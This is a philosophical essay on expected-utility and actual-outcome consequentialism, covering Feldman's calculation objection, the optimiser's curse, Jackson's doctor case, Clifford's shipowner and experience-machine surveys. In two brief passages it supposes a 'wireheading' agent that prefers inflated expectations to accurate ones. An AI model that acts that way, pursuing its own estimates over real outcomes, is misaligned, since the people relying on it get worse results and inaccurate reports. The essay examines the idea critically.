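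Feldman works through the calculation for a doctor choosing among drugs. She must first list her alternatives. Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States. The doctor could prescribe any two together, which gives about 288 million pairs even before she considers doses. Next she must list the possible outcomes of each alternative. An outcome is a complete way the world might go, so there are thousands and perhaps infinitely many. In one, the patient takes an aspirin, feels better, becomes affectionate towards his wife, and fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler.

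The doctor then has to put a value on that outcome. She doesn't know its true value, and her evidence may not support any particular number. Asking only how good she thinks it would be wouldn't help, because she has never thought about it. The same problems apply to its probability. Even if someone gave her all the numbers, she would still have perhaps a thousand multiplications to do for each of a million alternatives, and her patient would die before she finished.

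Defenders of expected utility generally admit that people have to approximate. Smart pointed out that we use rough estimates of likelihood in prudential decisions, and saw no reason to be stricter in ethics. He added that we may have to toss a penny when we cannot say which of two prospects we prefer. Feldman replies that an advocate of actual utility can say the same. If guessing is acceptable, an agent can guess which act will in fact have the best consequences, and expected utility loses the advantage for which people adopted it.

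This seems wrong, because the two guesses can differ. The woman without a test result would guess that going without treatment is best, since she is probably healthy. If she asks roughly how likely she is to be ill and how much she would lose in each case, she will have the treatment. Among a large number of women in her position, those who guessed in the first way would have futures worth 80 on average, compared with 86 for those who guessed in the second. If she instead guesses how much utility each act will actually produce, allowing for the ways she could be mistaken, she is estimating expected utility.

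The calculation can also be shorter than Feldman's version. An agent choosing between acts needs to consider only the differences between them, and most remote possibilities make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a parent who kills his children. They might have grown up to be mass murderers, but it is at least as likely that they would have cured serious diseases, and much more likely that they would have led ordinary happy lives. Similarly, if a patient is as likely to father a tyrant after one drug as after another, the doctor can ignore that possibility when choosing between the drugs. This assumes that the remote possibilities roughly balance, which could be false.

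Elizabeth Harman, commenting on Feldman's paper, suggested that a person might be good at intuiting which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it. Feldman replied that this would take the powers of a mathematical savant. It would if the person had to survey a list of a million numbers, but most people can see without a list that a doctor should not prescribe a drug at random.

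Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, accepts part of the complaint about guidance. He compares telling people to respond to climate change by maximising pleasure minus pain to a professor telling a student to "write a better paper". He thinks utilitarianism can guide us by our evidence but not by our beliefs, and argues that this does not make it false.

Feldman shows that people cannot fully carry out expected utility calculations. He allows that calculating is worthwhile in a few cases, such as a medical decision with few options and published success rates. In others he would consult an expert, follow conventional morality or flip a coin. An actual-outcome consequentialist can agree with all of this, because she can treat these methods as further guides and use whichever tends to lead to the best outcomes.

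### The optimiser's curse

Rough estimates have another defect, even when they are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a decision-maker who takes her estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. They define an option's "true value" as the expected utility she would calculate with unlimited time and money. Her estimate might instead come from a $50,000 consulting project, so it is a proxy for expected utility, which is itself a proxy for the actual outcome.

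Suppose three options all have a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which will usually have a positive error. The highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so on average she expects about 0.85 from an option worth 0.

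The average is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, it is around 2, according to an AI textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Someone who wanted only high expectations could get them by commissioning estimates of a growing number of worthless options.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to look best. The following figures are for three options with equally spaced true values and the same errors as before.

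| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A simulation error made the overestimates in the original paper too small (0.22 for a distance of 1 and 0.05 for a distance of 2). Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the error.

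Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overestimate of the chosen option's value is never negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or the decision-maker would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is 0 on average because the estimates are unbiased.

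The proof does not require the errors to be independent, but correlation affects the size of the curse. Suppose that two options are equally good and that each estimate is either one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate is too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average is 0, because a shared error does not favour either option.

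This is consistent with the law of total expectation, by which an agent who conditions on true evidence cannot expect to become too optimistic. An unbiased estimate is correct on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows the estimate and wants the true value. If she takes the estimate at face value, she ignores whatever she already knew about such options, so she is not conditioning as the law requires.

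Smith and Winkler propose that she should condition. Before seeing the estimates, she assigns a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true values. She then combines it with the estimates and chooses by the result. If the prior is normal with mean *m* and variance *t*², and the estimate V has normal errors with variance *s*², the revised estimate is

*m* + [*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)] × (V − *m*).

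This "shrinks" the estimate towards *m*, and the less reliable the estimate, the more it shrinks. If *m* is 0 and both variances are 1, she should halve every estimate. The highest of three raw estimates will then average about 1.2, while the true value of that option will average about 0.6, the same as its revised estimate.

Halving all the estimates does not change their order, so she makes the same choice here, but with a more realistic idea of what she will get. When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking them can also change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is labelled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box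 marked 60 and gets 45 coins, because each of the nine contains 45.

She could have avoided this by using the labels to estimate a prior. The nine uncertain labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes. The formula gives the box marked 60 a revised estimate of 48.6 + (5/71.5) × 11.4 = 49.4. Since this is just below 50, she would take the box with the exact label and get five more coins.

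Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a co-author of a similar paper recalls that both his paper and Smith and Winkler's used it.

Choosing the highest revised estimate does not bring the curse back if the prior and the description of the errors are correct. Another commenter objected that it should, because the revised estimates are just more estimates. But under those conditions, each revised estimate is the average true value of its option given everything she knows, including how the other options looked, so choosing the highest adds no bias.

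The proviso matters because if all three options are truly worth 0 and she uses a prior with a variance of 1, she only cuts her overestimate from 0.85 to 0.42. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from, and suggests choosing the option that could fall furthest short of its estimate, relative to its likely error, and still be acceptable. An actual-outcome consequentialist could not use acceptability as her standard of rightness, but she could use this method as a guide when she has no good basis for a prior.

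Nobody in these examples wants to be deceived. The analyst is honest and the labels are fair, and the overestimate comes entirely from selecting the highest figure. When an agent that wants coins learns of this error, it has a reason to shrink its estimates. A wireheading agent wants high expectations, so it would rather go on believing the label marked 60.

### Blameless wrongdoing

On the actual-outcome view, Alice acted wrongly when she bought the ticket, because the runaway died on the bus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents find this absurd enough to refute classic utilitarianism. Some utilitarians accept the conclusion but call her act blameless wrongdoing, because her motives were good and she was not responsible for a harm she could not have foreseen.

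Moore gave the same answer. When a careful choice turns out badly through an accident, he thought, we naturally say that the person is not to blame, which is different from saying that he acted rightly. A consequentialist has reason not to blame him, since blame could do no good and would probably do harm. Moore also accepted that a man who chooses what he has every reason to think will be worse, but by luck does what is best, has acted rightly, though he may deserve the strongest condemnation. Broad (1914) compared Moore's theory with Bertrand Russell's, which brought in probable consequences, and called Moore's simpler but at first sight much more paradoxical.

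The paradox is easier to accept because people already make both judgements. Alice can wish she had never bought the ticket without feeling guilty about it. But the reply needs an account of when a wrongdoer is blameless, and Feldman shows that expected utility does not provide one. He imagines a doctor who has been drinking, gives up on his calculations, and hands over the first free sample in the drawer, which happens to be the treatment with the highest expected utility. Another doctor checks his figures twice, but a burst of solar radiation affects his calculator, and he prescribes a treatment that does not have the highest expected utility, though it happens to cure the patient without side effects. Only the first doctor deserves blame, so blame seems to depend on how carefully a person decides.

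Moore thought the objection might be stronger if we ask, before the agent acts, what she ought to do. Alice has every reason to think that buying the ticket will be best, so surely she ought to buy it. Moore replied that we can be justified in saying something false, as long as it is very probable. On this view, we would be justified in telling Alice that she ought to buy the ticket, even though we would be mistaken.

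This works for Alice, whose credence in a safe arrival is 0.999, but not for the woman deciding about treatment without a test. The chance that she needs the treatment is only 0.2, so by Moore's standard it is probably false that she ought to have it, yet a sensible adviser would recommend it. To justify that advice, the actual-outcome consequentialist has to use Smart's word "rational" and say that the treatment is rational, though probably wrong. Critics of this view ask why the word that guides the decision should not be "right", and they press the question with a case in which a doctor chooses among drugs and the sensible prescription is certain not to be the best.

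## The view that expected utility is itself the standard

Expected-utility consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has higher expected utility. On this view, Alice acted rightly when she bought the bus ticket, despite the crash. The best-known argument for the view uses a case in which a sensible person chooses an act that she knows is not the best available.

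### The doctor's choice

Frank Jackson made the example well known in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), although Donald Regan had published a similar one in 1980. Jackson's paper is mainly about whether a consequentialist may favour her friends and family. He argues that she often may, because she can better predict how her acts will affect a few people she knows than how they will affect strangers. This argument relies on the view that an act's rightness depends on its probable results, and he uses the example to defend that view.

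In Feldman's version of the example, a doctor called Jill is treating a patient called John. Treatment B is sure to cure him but will have uncomfortable side effects. One of treatments A and C would cure him without side effects, and the other would kill him. Jill cannot tell which is which, so she gives each an even chance of being the cure.

| Prescription | Possible utilities | Expected utility |
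|---|---|---|
| A | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| B | +75 | 75 |
| C | +100 or −100 | 0 |
| Nothing | −50 | −50 |

Almost everyone who discusses the example agrees that Jill should prescribe B. But she knows that one of A and C would be better than B by 25, so on the actual-outcome view B is certain to be wrong. The woman who had treatment without a test faced a milder version of this problem, because her choice was only probably wrong. Moore could defend advising an act that is very probably the best, but B has no chance of being the best. If Jill wanted the best chance of acting rightly, she would toss a coin between A and C, and John would have an even chance of dying.

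In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) quotes Jackson's explanation of what has gone wrong. The fact that a drug would have the best results cannot guide Jill, because a guide to action has to be present to her mind in some way. Jackson thought any proper ethical theory needs "a story from the inside of an agent". Jill can work out that B has an expected utility of 75, so if its expected utility makes B right, she can find out what is right and do it.

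### The objectivist's answer

Mason calls the actual-outcome view "objectivism". Objectivists can answer much as they did about Alice. They can say that the right act is to prescribe whichever drug would cure John completely, but since Jill cannot identify it, she should be guided by expected utility, and nobody should blame her for prescribing B. Peter Graham (2010) goes a little further, holding that Jill *ought* to prescribe B although it is wrong, because people sometimes ought to do what they know is a lesser wrong to avoid risking a much greater one.

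Michael Zimmerman (2008), in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks objectivism conflicts with conscientiousness. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. If objectivism were true and Jill knew it, she would believe that prescribing B was wrong. Yet a conscientious doctor would prescribe B, so Zimmerman concludes that objectivism is false.

This argument depends on Jill having a safe treatment that she knows is second best. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, describes how an objectivist can handle a simpler case, in which a doctor withholds a drug because she does not know what is best for her patient. That doctor may be acting wrongly, but she does not believe that she is, so she has not gone against her conscience.

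Holly Smith (2011) replies in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* that so much cannot depend on the difference between being certain and being almost certain that an act is wrong. Suppose Jill has a credence of 0.9998 that objectivism is true. She is then nearly sure that B is wrong, but she should still prescribe it, because the alternative is to gamble with John's life. The same holds if her credence is 0.99998. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may run a risk of acting wrongly, and Smith can see no reason why such a person may run a risk of 0.99998 but not accept a certainty. I can't see one for a consequentialist either, since a consequentialist counts the harm to John and not any moral taint on Jill.

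Mason has a better argument, which starts from what consequentialists value. A tennis player has three strategies. One is sure to win her many points but lose her the match. Of the other two, one would win the match easily and the other would lose it badly, but she doesn't know which is which. She should gamble on one of those two, because points are worth nothing to her unless she wins. If only the best outcome had any value, Jill should gamble too. But a consequentialist values any amount of goodness, as a company values any amount of profit, and no sensible company would program its computers to invest only for the best chance of the highest possible return. Similarly, a cure with side effects is worth 75 to John even though a better cure exists.

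An objectivist who cares about outcomes can accept all of this and still call B wrong. Mason asks what "wrong" then adds to "not the best". Graham would say that some acts are more wrong than others, and that Jill should avoid risking the worst of them. Mason replies that if we can measure how much more wrong one act is than another, degrees of wrongness serve the same purpose as degrees of badness. If we can only rank acts by wrongness, Jill cannot use the ranking to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. The objectivist's view is consistent, but it uses "wrong" oddly, applying it to the act that Graham himself says Jill ought to do.

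Objectivists can also appeal to the way people take advice, as with Alice and her mechanic. Suppose a well-informed colleague tells Jill to prescribe A. Jill's own evidence favours B, but she would not reply that the colleague's advice is therefore false. Mason suggests that the colleague's remark is short for "the evidence from my point of view points to A", and that Jill would ask what the evidence was. Expected utility also explains why she would want to know. Learning which drug is the cure would raise the expected utility of her choice from 75 to 100, an instance of Good's theorem, so she can want the information without thinking that A was the right choice all along.

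### Credences or evidence

Zimmerman varies the example so that Jill's credences no longer match her evidence. Drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her indicates C. Zimmerman thinks that when Jill asks what she ought to do, telling her that she ought to prescribe A in one sense, B in another and C in a third doesn't help her. He favours C. He measures the value of an act with epistemic probabilities, which Smith explains as the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants.

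The credence version of expected-utility consequentialism uses the degrees of belief the agent actually has, and the evidence version uses the ones she ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Bob, who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying enough attention to notice that it is rotten. The meal was a good idea given his credences, but not given the evidence in front of him.

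Mason points out that a theorist has the same choice about values as about beliefs and probabilities. Jackson combines the agent's actual beliefs with the correct values, and Mason is not certain which probabilities he means. Mason uses the beliefs, probabilities and values of a reasonable agent, one who reasons well enough but not perfectly. She argues that actual beliefs could be crazy, and that a perfectly rational agent would never get into many of the situations that real people face.

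A theorist could instead use objective chances, as Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies do in a 1992 paper that Feldman discusses. But suppose John's blood type determines which drug will cure him. The chance that A will cure him may then already be 1, although Jill does not know it, in which case prescribing A has an objective value of 100. Jackson's example therefore counts against this version as much as against objectivism. Oddie and Menzies respond by adding a rule for choosing, which averages the possible chances, weighted by the agent's credences in them. By that rule A is worth 0 again, and Jill prescribes B.

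Smith argues that the evidence version has the same problem. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe treatment F or G. The worst possible outcome is worth −30 without treatment, −110 with F and −160 with G, because the treatments might leave the patient without the use of a hand. Harry has no idea of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the highest expected utility. Leaving it untreated still seems prudent, even though Harry knows that the evidence version counts this as wrong. Zimmerman's argument against objectivism would then also refute his own view, so Smith concludes that the argument is faulty.

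Mason replies that the credence version survives this example. Harry does not learn from his colleague's remark which treatment is better, so leaving the tremor alone may still be best by his own credences, just as B is for Jill. She thinks Smith's objection to the evidence version is right. Jill may know that a more reasonable doctor could tell from the same notes which drug was deadly, but she still cannot tell, and she should not guess. Mason therefore gives up Jackson's claim that the standard must be able to guide the agent, and defends the evidence version by appealing to the value of partial success.

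The credence version preserves Jill's perspective in Jackson's story, but under it, how she came by her credences makes no difference to what is right. If her credence that A is the cure is *p*, prescribing A is worth 200*p* − 100, which is more than 75 once *p* is above 0.875. Prescribing A would then be right by the credence version, whether a blood test or wishful thinking had made her that confident.

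### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants aboard. He doubts that it is seaworthy and thinks that perhaps he ought to have it overhauled at great expense. But he tells himself that it has come safely through many voyages, trusts in Providence, and puts aside his suspicions of the builders. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him. He would have been just as guilty, Clifford thought, if the ship had arrived safely.

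Suppose that the profit from a safe voyage is worth 10, a sinking is worth −1,000, and the evidence supports a 5 per cent risk of sinking. Repairing the ship first is worth 5. The shipowner begins with credences that fit his evidence, so his estimate for sailing without repairs is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5.

He then stifles his doubts until he believes that the risk is only 0.1 per cent:

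0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99.

This is exactly what Alice expected from the bus ticket.

| | Expected utility before he stifles his doubts | Expected utility by his later credences |
|---|---|---|
| Sail without repairs | −40.5 | 8.99 |
| Repair first | 5 | 5 |

A shipowner who wanted to maximise his own expectations would stifle his doubts, because he would end up with an estimate of 8.99 instead of 5. Expected-utility consequentialism implies that stifling them is wrong. He foresees that if he does so he will send the ship out unrepaired, and he must weigh that voyage by the credences he has now, which make it worth −40.5. It would be wrong even to try with little hope of success. If he had a 0.3 chance of convincing himself and would otherwise do the repairs, trying would be worth 0.3 × (−40.5) + 0.7 × 5 = −8.65, which is less than the 5 he could expect from doing the repairs without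 trying.

The actual-outcome view does less well here. It implies that if the ship would in fact arrive safely, as is 95 per cent likely, the shipowner was right to stifle his doubts, because he made 10 instead of 5.

But the credence version has its own unwelcome result on the day of sailing. By the shipowner's new credences, sailing is worth 8.99 and repairing is worth 5, so sailing is right and repairing would be wrong. Sailing looks better than repairing once he puts the risk below about 0.5 per cent, so he did not need to go as low as 0.1 per cent. The self-deceived owner therefore acts rightly in giving an order that would be wrong from an honest owner who kept his doubts, though the danger to the passengers is the same.

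### Where he went wrong

One reply is that the shipowner acted wrongly earlier, when he stifled his doubts. In doing so he chose an option worth −40.5 over one worth 5, and that difference already includes all of the danger to the passengers. His later order to sail can be right by his credences, but that doesn't excuse how he acquired them.

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith examined this pattern and called the earlier act, by which a person worsens his own knowledge or fails to improve it, a "benighting act". She asked whether someone who is to blame for such an act is also to blame for the wrong he later does unwittingly. In one of her examples, a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. A consequentialist can leave Smith's question open and still hold the shipowner responsible for the deaths, because he foresaw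 when he stifled his doubts that he was putting the passengers at risk.

This reply works if he foresaw that at some moment. Self-deception is often more gradual. He might recall the ship's safe voyages one evening and the builder's good name the next, and each time think that he was only considering the matter fairly. On the credence version, which judges acts by his credences at the time, neither these reflections nor letting the ship sail would have been wrong, even though his evidence supported a 5 per cent risk throughout.

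The evidence version avoids this because, whatever the shipowner believes on the day of sailing, his evidence still makes the voyage worth −40.5, so he ought to do the repairs. Clifford condemned him for much the same reason. But the shipowner cannot use the evidence version to guide his decision, since he will estimate the voyage at 8.99 and think he is right to sail. Jackson made the same complaint about objectivism. Mason can accept this limitation, because she does not require a standard to be usable by every agent. The shipowner may also have a reason to distrust his confidence, if he remembers that he used to have doubts and cannot remember learning anything that answered them.

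A third approach assesses the whole plan by the shipowner's credences at the start. Stifling his doubts and then sailing is worth −40.5, while keeping them and repairing the ship is worth 5, so the sailing is wrong because it belongs to a bad plan. His plan can still allow for learning. He could plan to repair the ship unless a surveyor finds it sound, just as the woman with the medical test planned to have treatment only after a positive result. As long as he changes his beliefs only by conditioning on true evidence, he will later want to follow the best plan.

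The reply based on plans has trouble because people also improve their beliefs without new evidence. Suppose the shipowner discovers that his figure of 5 per cent came from an arithmetic mistake, and that the same evidence supports 0.1 per cent. He should now sail, although his initial credences favoured repairs. The evidence version gets this right because it depends on what the evidence supports, regardless of what he first concluded from it. For the same reason, it handles Clifford's case better than the other two replies.

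The weak point of the evidence version is evidence that the agent no longer has. If the shipowner burned a surveyor's warning and truly forgot it, his remaining evidence might support a risk of 0.1 per cent, and then the evidence version too would make it right for him to sail. Its defender would have to say that burning the warning was wrong, given the evidence the shipowner had at the time.

### Evidence he never collects

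The shipowner could also avoid the warning before it reached him. Take a different ship, which looks sound. In 8 per cent of ships like her, hidden rot creates a 5 per cent risk of sinking, and the rest are safe. The risk on his evidence is therefore 0.4 per cent, and sailing without repairs is worth

0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × (−40.5) = 5.96.

This is better than repairing, which is worth 5. A free survey would show whether she has rot, so he could repair her if she does and sail at once if she does not. That is worth 0.08 × 5 + 0.92 × 10 = 9.6. The survey is worth 3.64 to him, so on either version he ought to have it done.

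Suppose that he refuses the survey, and that by the day of sailing it is too late for one. His beliefs are not at fault, since his credence of 0.4 per cent matches the risk on his evidence. Both versions therefore imply that he is now right to sail. Replacing credences with evidence dealt with Clifford's shipowner, but it makes no difference here. Looking at the whole plan does not help much either, because the best plan began with a survey that he can no longer have, and sailing has the higher expected utility of his two remaining options.

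A defender of the evidence version might count evidence as available if the agent could have collected it. This makes the sailing wrong if the ship has rot, but it also brings back Jackson's problem. Suppose Jill could have ordered a blood test last week that would have shown A was the cure. If the result counts as part of her evidence, she ought to prescribe A today, although she still cannot tell A from the drug that would kill John.

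It seems better to accept that the shipowner was right to sail but wrong to refuse the survey. By the credences he had when he refused, refusing lowered expected utility by 3.64, and it exposed the passengers to a danger he could have discovered at no cost. He had the same reasons to sail as an owner who never had the chance of a survey, so this verdict does not seem too lenient even if the ship sinks.

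Wanting high expectations would not have given him a reason to refuse the survey either. An honest survey corrupts no beliefs, so his later estimate would also average 9.6 with the survey and 5.96 without it. He has a reason to refuse only if he wants something else, such as being able to sail at once and act rightly in doing so. He is certain of that without a survey but has only a 0.92 chance of it with one. An owner who refuses for this reason is treating the standard of rightness as a test to pass, when its purpose was to help him bring about good outcomes.

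## The view that expectations and experiences are part of what matters

By stifling his doubts, Clifford's shipowner was able to watch the ship leave with an easy mind, a benefit the earlier figures left out. If pleasant states of mind have value, a consequentialist has to add his comfort to the utility of what he did. But stifling his doubts and sailing was worth 45.5 less than repairing the ship, and his comfort can hardly have been worth that much when the whole profit from a safe voyage was worth 10. Where the comfort is large and the danger small, however, the comfort can outweigh the expected loss, so on some theories of value an agent can make the outcome better by raising her own expectations.

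### Electrodes and the experience machine

Hedonism about well-being is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for her. A hedonist can still want to win a Nobel Prize, but only for the pleasure it brings.

In 1973 Smart, a utilitarian, drew on Olds and Milner's rats to imagine where this might lead. He described a bald man with electrodes in his skull that give him the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Automatic factories do most of the work, and the man spends his free hours stimulating himself. Smart's first reaction was that ethical planning surely should not end in this, but he found it hard to say what a utilitarian could object to. The usual complaint about bodily pleasures is that they get in the way of later ones, and electrodes might not. He suggested that we hesitate to call the man happy because calling someone happy partly expresses our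 own contentment at the prospect of being in his state, and most of us are not content at the prospect of being in this man's.

Smart also assigned positive value to pleasure in something false. He imagined a universe containing only a sadist, who delights in his false belief that other people exist and are in torment. Smart disagreed with Moore and preferred this universe to an empty one, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

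Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), combines brain electrodes with false beliefs. It stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints his later version, in which she enters for life and forgets doing so. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter, and many philosophers took this refusal as a refutation of hedonism.

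A hedonist who plugs into the machine does not make the same mistake as JGWeissman's wireheading agent. Suppose a woman cares only about her own pleasure and thinks her real future is equally likely to contain 60 units of it or 40. She thinks the machine has a 0.9 chance of working, which would give her 90 units, and a 0.1 chance of failing, which would give her 0. Her expected utility is 50 if she stays out and 0.9 × 90 = 81 if she plugs in. She knows that the novel will not exist. She plugs in because she expects more of what she values, and her calculation does not include her later opinion of her life.

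The hedonist's later opinion would be accurate. Inside the machine she will be wrong about nearly everything except how much she is enjoying herself, which is the only thing that counts on her theory. Expected perceived utility therefore equals expected utility. A pill that would convince her that next year will be blissful, when it will be dull, does create a gap between the two. A hedonist counts the pleasure of looking forward to the year but not the bliss, since nobody will feel it. So even a hedonist has to distinguish good outcomes from high expectations.

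The theory of well-being that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls subjective desire-satisfactionism nearly erases the distinction. It holds that a person is better off when she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not she is. If the agent in JGWeissman's example wanted a world worth 10, option A would be good for her on this theory simply because she would believe she had one. The more common theory requires that she actually get what she wants. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so on that theory they would be worse off in the machine.

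A hedonist who distinguishes kinds of pleasure can also refuse the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who is pleased that her daughter gets good grades. On this account, the mother's pleasure is an attitude to a fact rather than a sensation, so she can have it only if her daughter does get good grades. A machine could reproduce the warm feeling, but not the grades that this pleasure requires.

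### The people outside the machine

The woman who expects 81 from the machine is an egoist. The classic utilitarians counted everyone's pleasure, so they would also have to count the people she leaves behind. Suppose she has two children who would each lose 30 if she went. Her gain of 31 is then smaller than their combined loss of 60, so an impartial hedonist in her place would stay.

Plugging in would also create a gap for the impartial hedonist. If her programme includes bringing about world peace, she will believe that billions of people are enjoying it. Their pleasure would count towards utility on her view, but it does not exist. For her, the machine resembles option A.

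Nozick tried to remove the children from the problem by stipulating that other people can use the machines too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this isn't enough to make plugging in right for a hedonistic utilitarian, as long as anyone remains outside. If she stayed out, she might persuade two or more people to enter, and two blissful lives are better than one. The argument assumes that she would succeed, but its general point is sound. An impartial hedonist has no objection to a world of people in machines, but she should be among the last to go in, and she would also have to think about future generations.

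### Why people refuse

The argument against hedonism is an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, and the best explanation is supposed to be that contact with reality is valuable in itself. Felipe De Brigard (2010) proposed instead that they refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who already have a real life may refuse the machine only because it would be a change.

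De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all along because of an error, and asks if you would like to leave. If you stay, you will forget the conversation. De Brigard gave versions of the story to American undergraduates, about 24 for each. In one, your real life is in a maximum-security prison. In another, you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In a third, you learn nothing about your real life, and in a fourth, you learn only that it is not at all like the life you have known.

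Basil Smith (2011) ran a version like the fourth, with more emphasis on having to start again in reality, on a more varied sample from two countries. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the status quo from the choice altogether. His participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had been in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, used the same story but made Boris equally happy in both lives. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asked people to choose for themselves, and told some of them that their family and friends had all decided to enter their own machines.

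| Scenario | Choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already inside, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already inside, real life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Already inside, real life not described (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already inside, real life very different (De Brigard) | 59% |
| Already inside, must start again outside (Basil Smith) | 71% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 55% |
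| Boris, equally happy in either life (Rowland) | 10% |
| Own choice (Weijers) | 42% |
| Own choice, family and friends have gone in (Weijers) | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates De Brigard's result with only the prison version, in which 13 per cent chose reality. This makes the effect look too large, because wanting to avoid prison is not a bias. The Monaco version is better evidence, because people who refuse Nozick's machine out of a preference for reality should also want to leave one for a real life as a millionaire, and only half of the respondents did. However, the samples were small, and De Brigard did not ask any group the original question. The 16 per cent figure comes from students Weijers asked in New Zealand.

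Basil Smith objected that staying put is not always irrational, because people who leave the machine lose everyone they know and may reasonably want to keep them. Weijers's later figures fit this suggestion, since the machine became much more attractive once family and friends had gone. But their departure also made the real future lonelier and so less pleasant. The rise from 42 to 68 per cent therefore doesn't show whether people wanted real relationships or the pleasure that relationships bring.

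De Brigard still holds his view, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds risk aversion as a further reason why people might refuse the machine without valuing reality. The reasons people give offer some support for this. About a third of those who refused Nozick's original machine in Weijers's test seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at accepting the terms. Guido Löhr (2018) found such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

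Rowland objects that a majority in favour of the machine would not prove hedonism. The machine offered Boris a far more enjoyable life, and someone who values both pleasure and reality may think that enough pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasurable, 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one.

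The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland's study is severely undermined because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Hedonists forced to choose at random should also have split about evenly between the two lives. This seems a good reply, but the result doesn't show how much weight people give reality. When pleasure is equal, even the slightest preference for reality decides the choice, so the 90 per cent figure measures only how many people give reality some weight. The other version of Boris's choice suggests that many people give it only limited weight.

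Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) offer hedonists another reply. They think people prefer the real life because it contributes to the world, so a moral judgement about the life influences their judgement of how good it is for the person living it. Participants in these studies were told to ignore effects on others, but may not have been able to.

The experiments do not refute hedonism, but they give it little support. They fit best with the view that many people care about both pleasure and reality. A consequentialist who shares those people's values would place the value of a happy delusion somewhere between zero and the value a hedonist would give it. She would have to weigh pleasant experiences against what they lack, and could not dismiss option A without considering how the agent would feel.

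### Anticipation as a good

Even without a machine that controls their experiences, people can enjoy expecting a future that will not happen. They look forward to holidays and dread operations, and these feelings are pleasant or unpleasant whatever happens later. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) trace the idea that anticipation has value to Bentham, Hume and other early writers. Standard economic models describe people who plan carefully for the future but get no pleasure from anticipating it.

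George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled such feelings in 1982. In their model, workers choose an industry while their beliefs are still accurate, and foresee that if they choose a dangerous one, they will later talk themselves out of their fear. They may then fail to invest in safety equipment. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy (2001) made a person's utility depend on her beliefs about the future in order to model anxiety and hope.

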